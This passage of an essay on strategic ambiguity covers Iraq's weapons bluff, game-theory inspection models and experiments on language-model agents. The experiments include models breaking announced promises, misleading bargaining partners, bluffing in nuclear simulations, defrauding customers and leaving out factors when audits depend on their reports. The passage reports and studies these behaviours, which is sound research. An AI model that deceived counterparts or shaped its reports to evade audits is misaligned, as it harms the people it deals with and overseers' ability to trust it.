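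The best evidence is what Saddam said after his capture. FBI agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him, according to the National Security Archive (2009), which obtained the records. In the FBI's report of a June 2004 interview, he says that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, which he considered less of a threat than being exposed to Iran. Duelfer wrote more directly, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that Saddam had explained he was deliberately ambiguous in order to deter Iran.

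There is also some evidence from before the war. When Saddam revealed to his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, someone suggested removing all doubt about it. He refused, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. (Baliga and Sjöström, whose model appears below, take this from an American military study of captured Iraqi records.)

But the bluff was strange, because Iraq officially said it had no weapons. The bluff would have worked only if Iran disbelieved this true statement. The Survey Group did name Iran as the chief motive for Saddam's weapons policy, but it was referring to his plan to rebuild the weapons once sanctions had ended. The Group judged that his primary goal from 1991 to 2003 was to get the sanctions lifted, and doubt about his weapons kept the sanctions in place.

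A prisoner's account of his own strategy is also weak evidence, especially when the strategy ended in disaster and bluffing sounds better than failing to convince anyone. The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* reports that Saddam told the FBI he should have let the UN witness the destruction of the weapons. This regret would be odd if he had wanted doubt about the weapons all along.

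### Confessions that looked like guilt

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers another explanation. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal about their past programs. Continued denial would keep the sanctions in place, but so might further revelations, because each one showed that Iraq had been lying.

An honest confession can increase suspicion. Suppose that, of 1,000 governments, 800 never hid a weapons program, 100 hid one but have since destroyed it, and 100 are still hiding one. Suppose also that 60 of the governments that destroyed their programs confess to having had them, and 30 of those still hiding one make a partial confession to look cooperative. Before anyone confesses, the chance that a given government is hiding weapons is 10%. Among those that confess, it is 30 out of 90, or 33%, even though governments that destroyed their programs are twice as likely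 to confess as those still hiding one.

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed much more, including the extent of its biological weapons program. According to *The Icarus Trap*, the revelations only deepened the belief among inspectors and American leaders that there was more to find.

Saddam also had to rely on subordinates. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the people who carry out a decision have different information or interests from the person who made it. People within the Iraqi state also disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny, according to the University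 of Oxford's summary of another of her talks.

The Survey Group's description of the government makes this believable. Senior officials feared Saddam, and his son Qusay exaggerated good military news to avoid displeasing him. In late 2002 Qusay boasted that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. The minister for military industry replied that it was 100 times weaker, which angered Qusay. Officials who tell their own president what he wants to hear are unlikely to give foreign inspectors a consistent account.

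Iraq never made a straightforward attempt to disclose the truth, which is a difficulty for this explanation. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to cooperate enough to end the sanctions while keeping the expertise to rebuild his weapons. His vice president said that in 2002 Saddam put Qusay on the committee handling the inspections to keep watch over it, because he was unhappy with its concessions to the UN. Duelfer added that the regime scrambled the signs it knew inspectors would look for.

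Still, the cheater's dilemma explains more of the record. It explains why cooperation made so little difference after 1995 and why Saddam regretted the secret destruction, neither of which follows from a plan to deter Iran. The two explanations are compatible. Doubt about Iraq's weapons may have begun as a by-product of concealment, and Saddam may then have found it useful enough that he wouldn't accept the humiliation of removing it. The Survey Group warned that many detainees avoided incriminating themselves or blamed people who were dead or absent, so his motives may never be certain.

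### When doubt can replace weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, examine when a bluff like this would work and who would benefit. In their model, a small power secretly decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist, who attacks only if they think the small power is probably unarmed.

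In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed and unarmed countries can both refuse inspection. Weapons deter opportunists, which gives an armed country a reason to show them. But the model includes a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists. An armed leader who reveals his arsenal may be taken for a crazy one, which makes an attack more likely. He therefore also has a reason to stay silent, so silence need not be read as weakness.

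The numbers in the following example are invented, and the sums leave out the rare crazy leaders and the small cost of an inspection.

- Trying to arm costs the small power 1.6 and succeeds half the time.
- An attack costs it 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed.
- The big power's leader gains something between −5 and 5 by attacking, with all values equally likely.
- The big power loses 8 if it attacks an armed country and 4 if it leaves one alone.

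With full disclosure, half of the possible leaders attack an unarmed country, but only the 10% who gain more than 4 attack an armed one. A successful weapons program therefore reduces the small power's expected loss from 5 to 0.2. Even with a 50% chance of failure, the program is well worth its cost of 1.6, so the small power always tries to arm.

Without inspections, nobody can see the small power's weapons, so having them doesn't make an attack less likely. They only reduce the harm from an attack, by 8. An attempt to arm succeeds half the time, so its expected benefit is 4 times the chance of an attack, which equals its cost when that chance is 40%. The big power attacks 40% of the time if it thinks there is a 25% chance that the small power is armed. In equilibrium, the small power therefore tries to arm half the time.

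| | Full disclosure | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 50% |
| Small power is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Big power attacks | 30% | 40% |
| Small power's average payoff | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Big power's average payoff | −1.35 | −0.2 |

Without inspections, the small power arms less, so both sides do better even though there are more attacks. This holds for every possible leader of the big power, including opportunists who would have liked to know whether the small power was armed.

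So better detection can hurt both sides, depending on how much weapons cost. If an attempt costs 1.8, the big power still prefers ambiguity, but the small power does slightly better with disclosure (−4.4 instead of −4.5). At a cost of 1.3, the small power arms so often even without inspections that some opportunists prefer to know whether it is armed. Above 1.9, an ordinary small power can stay unarmed even when everyone can see that it is, and the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

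Baliga and Sjöström also find an equilibrium in which the big power's leader can ask for inspections. Opportunists make a tough demand, and the small power responds by trying to arm, since an inspection would expose it as weak. Doves send a conciliatory message, and so do hawks, because they want the small power unarmed when they attack. This equilibrium fails if hawks are too common, because the small power then stops believing conciliatory messages.

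### War against a state that is not arming

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, opportunists attack countries that they believe are weak. Iran could have viewed Iraq that way, but the United States said it invaded because Iraq was armed and becoming more dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study this second kind of attack in *Known Unknowns*. When a state invests in weapons that will make it much stronger, its rival can start a preventive war before the weapons are ready.

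If the rival can see the state arming, the state knows that arming would bring an attack, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. If arming may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes when the state has no weapons to find.

An invented example shows how this depends on the detection rate. A weapons program costs the target 2 and brings it 10 if the rival leaves it alone. A strike costs the target 20 and the rival 2, while a rival that lets the target arm loses 10. If the target is arming, the rival finds proof with probability d, and it never finds false proof. If the rival struck only when it had proof, secretly arming would earn the target

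10(1 − d) − 20d − 2 = 8 − 30d,

which is positive as long as d is below about 27%. Below that rate, both sides randomise.

| Detection rate | Target arms | Rival strikes without proof | Target's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | −16 | −2 |
| 10% | 22% | 71% | −14.3 | −2 |
| 20% | 24% | 50% | −10 | −2 |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | −4 | −2 |
| 27% or more | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

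When the rival strikes without proof, the target is innocent 80% of the time. The rival knows this but strikes anyway, because a 20% chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 2.

Better detection never hurts either side here, and both get peace once detection is above 27%. Below that, improvements help only the target. The rival, like the challenger in the constructed example, gains nothing because the target responds by arming slightly more often.

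### An all-clear that doesn't prevent an attack

Intelligence can also raise false alarms. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a stronger country whose spying system is equally accurate whether or not a weaker country has a bomb. The weaker country can build a bomb, not build one but keep its facilities closed, or not build one and open its facilities to prove it. The stronger country can't tell whether the weaker country's leader could open them without much difficulty or would lose so much face that being attacked would be preferable.

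In the main example, 90% of leaders are of the proud kind and the spying is 80% accurate. Out of 1,000 countries, the 100 with less proud leaders open their facilities. Of the other 900, about 738 build a bomb and 162 don't. The spies give the all-clear to about 129 of the 162 countries without a bomb, but also to 148 of those with one, so a country that gets the all-clear still has a 53% chance of having a bomb. The stronger country is undecided about attacking at exactly that probability, and it attacks 37.5% of the time.

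So a country may be attacked even if it has no bomb and the other side's intelligence correctly reports that it has none. Jelnov and his co-authors suggest that this was arguably Saddam's situation, but that part of the comparison is weak because American intelligence agencies reported in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The next table is calculated from their formulas, using the payoffs in their example.

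| Accuracy | Countries that build a bomb | Attacks on those that refuse inspection but have no bomb | Proud leader's payoff | Stronger country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 84% | 0.108 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 11% | 9% | 0.145 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 6% | 4% | 0.148 | 0.94 |

In this model, better intelligence never lowers either side's expected payoff, but it doesn't always mean fewer bombs. Between 60% and 80% accuracy, the stronger country becomes less willing to attack after an all-clear, so building a bomb and hoping the spies miss it becomes more attractive. Above 85.7%, the stronger country never attacks after an all-clear, and doesn't always attack even after an alarm. (The paper prints this threshold as 81.8%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

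Good intelligence also makes countries less open. When it is 90% accurate, the less proud leaders stop admitting inspectors, because an innocent country is fairly safe without inspections. Jelnov and colleagues point out that a country might even want to leak information to the spies watching it, if that were easier than opening its facilities.

Iraq did admit inspectors in 2002, but this didn't settle whether it had banned weapons. Although opening the facilities is conclusive in the model, Iraq could open every building it had and still not account for 6,500 bombs.

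### Better inspection, or none

The war went badly for both sides. Saddam lost power and was executed in 2006. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died, and the weapons that were the main justification for the war didn't exist. If everyone had been able to see in 2002 that Iraq had no stockpiles, that justification would have collapsed, and both sides would probably have been better off.

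It isn't certain, though, partly because scholars still disagree about why the war happened. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's supposed weapons and its links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, proof of disarmament might only have changed the official reason for invading.

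Knowing a state's weapons is different from knowing its intentions. An observer who could see both in Iraq would have found empty warehouses and a president who hoped to rebuild his arsenal after sanctions. In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect detection brings peace because it would reveal any future attempt to arm in time to stop it. A perfect inspection in 2002 would have had the same effect only if monitoring had continued for years afterwards.

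The comparison with no inspection at all is much more speculative. Inspections were part of the terms that ended the Gulf War, so without them the terms would have been different, and the war might have continued longer in 1991. Iraq might also have kept its weapons, since it destroyed them while inspectors were looking for them. Keeping them could have deterred an invasion or brought one sooner.

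The years from 1998 to 2002 come closest to a test, because Iraq had no UN inspectors then. The United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998 but didn't invade, and Iraq didn't rebuild its stockpiles. But sanctions continued, and the Survey Group believed Saddam avoided starting new weapons programs because discovery would have revived support for them. The attacks of September 2001 then made the American government much less willing to tolerate doubt. Nobody can say how those years would have gone if inspectors had never come and sanctions had never depended on them.

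### Weapons and code

Iraq's difficulty resembles that of the defender who shows 49 harmless modules and can't prove that there isn't a fiftieth. A program's owner has an advantage because he can hand over the whole text, which a rival can copy and run as often as he likes under simulated attacks. Nobody could run such tests on Iraq to see whether it would use chemical weapons, and nobody can inspect weapons that have been destroyed. If Iraq's arsenal had been a program, Iraq could have deleted the dangerous part and shown the rest.

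Because programs can be copied, deleting a file in front of witnesses doesn't show that the program is gone, unlike destroying a chemical bomb. The owner would have to prove that no other version exists, as Iraq was asked to prove that it had no hidden weapons, and a program is far easier to hide.

Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might be armed and the United States to believe he wasn't, but both could read the same inspectors' reports. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack first if it is becoming strong. In the model, whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. In most of the program games above, each program faces a single opponent. Two programs can also exchange information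 inside a sealed box, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposal, without a third party learning anything. Iraq could not reassure the United States in this way without also informing Iran.

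## Language-model agents that announce one move and play another

Researchers can have a language model, an AI system that generates text from written instructions, play the same game hundreds of times, whereas a real crisis like the one over Iraq can't be rerun. They can record what the model announces, what it does and what it writes in private. In most of these experiments, though, the other players can't check a promise or a threat before responding to it.

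### Promises over dinner

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. The tests covered six games and 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, each run 20 times for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose its actual move. Announcements were free and not binding. No agent could see another's plan, code or reasoning, but after each round all of them learned who had kept their word.

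In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each agent gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one, but each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do. When all five agents were GPT-5.2, they broke 96.7% of their announcements, promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4%, but they announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned almost 3 each. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't always mean that agents are exploiting each other.

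The rate of broken announcements also depended on the game. When everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements and Claude broke none. In a game where someone must volunteer or everyone loses, Claude broke 61.9% of its announcements.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, about 90% of their first-round announcements were false promises to order cheaply. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order expensive meals. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, but they still earned only 2 each. They had no reason to keep making false promises, since they gained nothing from promises that nobody believed.

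Llama did badly in groups with Claude agents because it behaved as if announcements were binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing all their promises.

In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. The setup may have produced some of this planning, because the prompt asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say in public, and the agent saw its plan again before acting. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, left out the planning stage and assigned the agents their promises. Across nine models and six one-shot games, agents departed from the assigned promise in 56.6% of scenarios. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these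 departures, and for most of the nine models it usually found no acknowledgement that the agent was breaking a promise. How deliberate such breaches appear may depend largely on what the prompt asks for.

In other experiments, models kept their promises more reliably. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game about contributing to a common fund in which the least reliable model, Qwen, broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reasoning models never cooperated without communication but coordinated perfectly once they could exchange nonbinding messages.

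### Bargainers who lie and still lose

An agent can also misstate its type, as an imitator does. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two Claude models, two GPT models and Qwen3.5-9B bargain over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each model bargained against a copy of itself in 320 negotiations. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and a deal was always possible. Both sides sent a message and an offer in each of up to six rounds.

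In some negotiations both sides knew both limits, in some only one side did, and in the rest each side knew only its own. Neither side could verify a claim about a limit it hadn't been told. A judge model scored honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3. It seldom lied outright but regularly misled, for example by calling a heavily marked-up price fair.

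In these negotiations, the informed side got only 30% to 38% of the gain from trade, averaged over buyers and sellers, though in theory it should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors explain that the uninformed side made ambitious opening demands and the informed side made concessions.

In all five models, a side did worse when it alone could see the other's limit than when both sides could see or neither could. This partial transparency was not the worst arrangement for the two sides combined, since nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. The cause seems to be poor bargaining, because the informed side knew how far the other could go and so could have ignored the opening demand.

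The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using its share of the gain as the reward. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the available gain and its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised prices by a similar amount and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price was so high that the untrained buyer lost money by trading. When one model learned both roles by bargaining against itself, fewer deals went through and the two sides together earned less. The trained model's messages could stay as bland as before while its offers became extreme, so more skilful lying may not explain its better prices.

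### When models can read each other's programs

In program games, an agent's code is its commitment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had Kimi K2 agents write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each pairing played ten times, with ten chances to rewrite the programs. Before rewriting, each agent could read its opponent's previous program, and each program also received its opponent's current code when it ran.

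The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. A judge model looked for feints, meaning programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Only the agents told to deceive used them often, and they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Since everyone could always read the code, the experiment doesn't show whether hiding it would have led to more feints.

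The programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first round and then relied increasingly on the opponent's past moves. Models can also misread code. In a separate test, they judged whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperator over ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, or 84% when the researchers scrambled the names in the code. Those programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

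*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in prose instead of code. Each of nine documents describes when to share a sum of money equally and when to take it all. For every pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied one to the other. The most successful strategy shared only with those that would share with it. The published decisions and payoffs give it a score of 59.1, compared with 40.4 for a strategy that always took the money. The latter scored lower because only one other strategy would share with it.

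A player in this game can't show one document and follow another, because the same text is both read and carried out. Tennenholtz's shared computer gave the same guarantee. Misreading is still a risk, and Glass reports that strict rules sometimes misfired against cooperative strategies.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score, instead of a text, for how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with ten decisions collected at each step. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

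Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the researchers said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent that could invent its own score could therefore exploit these models.

Reading another model's reasoning also made agents more trusting. Kundu and his co-authors compared models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of knowledge, where their answers often differed. When the similarity score measured actual agreement, agents averaged 1.02 in the prisoner's dilemma, barely above the 1 they would get if both defected. When models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. They cooperated more because they judged themselves more similar than their answers showed. None of these models was trying to seem similar, but an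 agent that was trying might only need to write familiar-sounding explanations.

### Nuclear threats and small acts of revenge

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Rivals could compare past signals with past actions, but they couldn't inspect each other's reasoning or plans.

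Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Some mismatches were the opposite of bluffs. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear it mostly went further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 did bluff in one game against Gemini, signalling a major escalation on turn 18 and then doing very little. On turn 19, with a deadline approaching, it signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose to launch one, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, and it predicted a conventional attack. That record was a poor guide because the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by holding back.

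The models threatened nuclear action in every game, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. The other threats were not necessarily bluffs, since a threat may succeed or its condition may never arise. Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, so even a credible threat had limited power to deter.

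*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses prompts that instruct models never to give in to bluffs and always to give in to highly effective threats.

There is little evidence that models are vindictive. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a contribution game with costly punishment, in which the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. An agent did retaliate in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), where two agents chose quantities and a larger quantity lowered the other's profit. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other chose 5, then returned to a cooperative 3.75 after the first backed down. But by the paper's profit formula, the most profitable reply to 5.625 was about 4.7, so choosing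 5 instead lowered the retaliating agent's profit by less than half a percent.

### Do models respond to the chance of being caught?

Few experiments vary how likely a lie is to fail. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models that could falsely tell a customer, also played by a model, that they weren't eligible for something they were owed. More trusting customers caught far fewer lies, with detection falling from 72% to 32% in one version of the test and from 95% to 57% in the other, but the frequency of lying changed much less. These averages cover 11 models that lied fairly often even to suspicious customers. The result also doesn't show that models would ignore a stated chance of detection, because a customer's trust is a vaguer cue.

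The rule for choosing what to check can also affect how much a model discloses. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of auditing models that report which factors influenced a result. Five models left out more of the real factors when the audit depended on what they reported than when it didn't.

Instructions can outweigh any of this. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models playing experts tried to defraud customers by default, but almost stopped when told to prefer fair or efficient outcomes. Payne's models had to state a signal and an action separately, which suggests that the two might differ. How often a model lies under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often it will lie under another.

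A model's private reasoning can't establish what it intended either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and his co-authors call their measure self-reported premeditation, because a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise treats private logs as a record of the considerations a model put into words, not as a reliable view of its hidden state.

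### An experiment with a known detection rate

A better test would state the detection rate and vary it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) offers a starting point with a game in which players make claims and can challenge each other's. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation, so is indifferent between challenging and not when one third of the claims are bluffs. The models differed widely in how they played. The better test would add to this game a check that sometimes misses a bluff.

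The payoffs could come from the constructed example of defenders and challengers in the first section. A computer would play the real retaliators and retaliate automatically, so their commitment would never be in doubt. Models would play the other defenders and the challengers, and both sides would know the detection rate.

| Setting | Non-retaliators who should bluff | Passers the challenger should leave alone |
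|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 50% | 10% |
| Detection rate of 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| No inspection, attacking a retaliator loses 8 instead of 6 | 67% | 10% |
| No inspection, being left alone is worth 20 instead of 10 | 50% | 5% |

The theory predicts that bluffing rises from 50% with no inspection to 83% at a detection rate of 0.4, whereas a model that became more cautious as detection improved would bluff less. The last two rows test the rule that each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also derives. Under this rule, doubling the payoff from a successful bluff should not change how often a model bluffs, whereas a model that looked only at its own payoffs would probably bluff more.

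About 135 independent decisions by non-retaliators in each setting would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% bluffing rate from a 67% rate. Kundu and colleagues collected ten decisions per step, which would be far too few. The models should also play many rounds against changing opponents and see the results, because Huck and Müller's participants needed practice before most of them committed. The instructions should avoid words such as "bluff", and researchers should repeat the test with different wording. They could let challengers read the defenders' reasoning in half of the runs, but they should count actions rather than stated intentions.

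In a second version, defenders could write their own retaliation programs, and the challenger could read a random selection of modules, as in the earlier example of a hidden override. A defender might disguise the override as ordinary code, so researchers would have to measure how often challengers recognised it.
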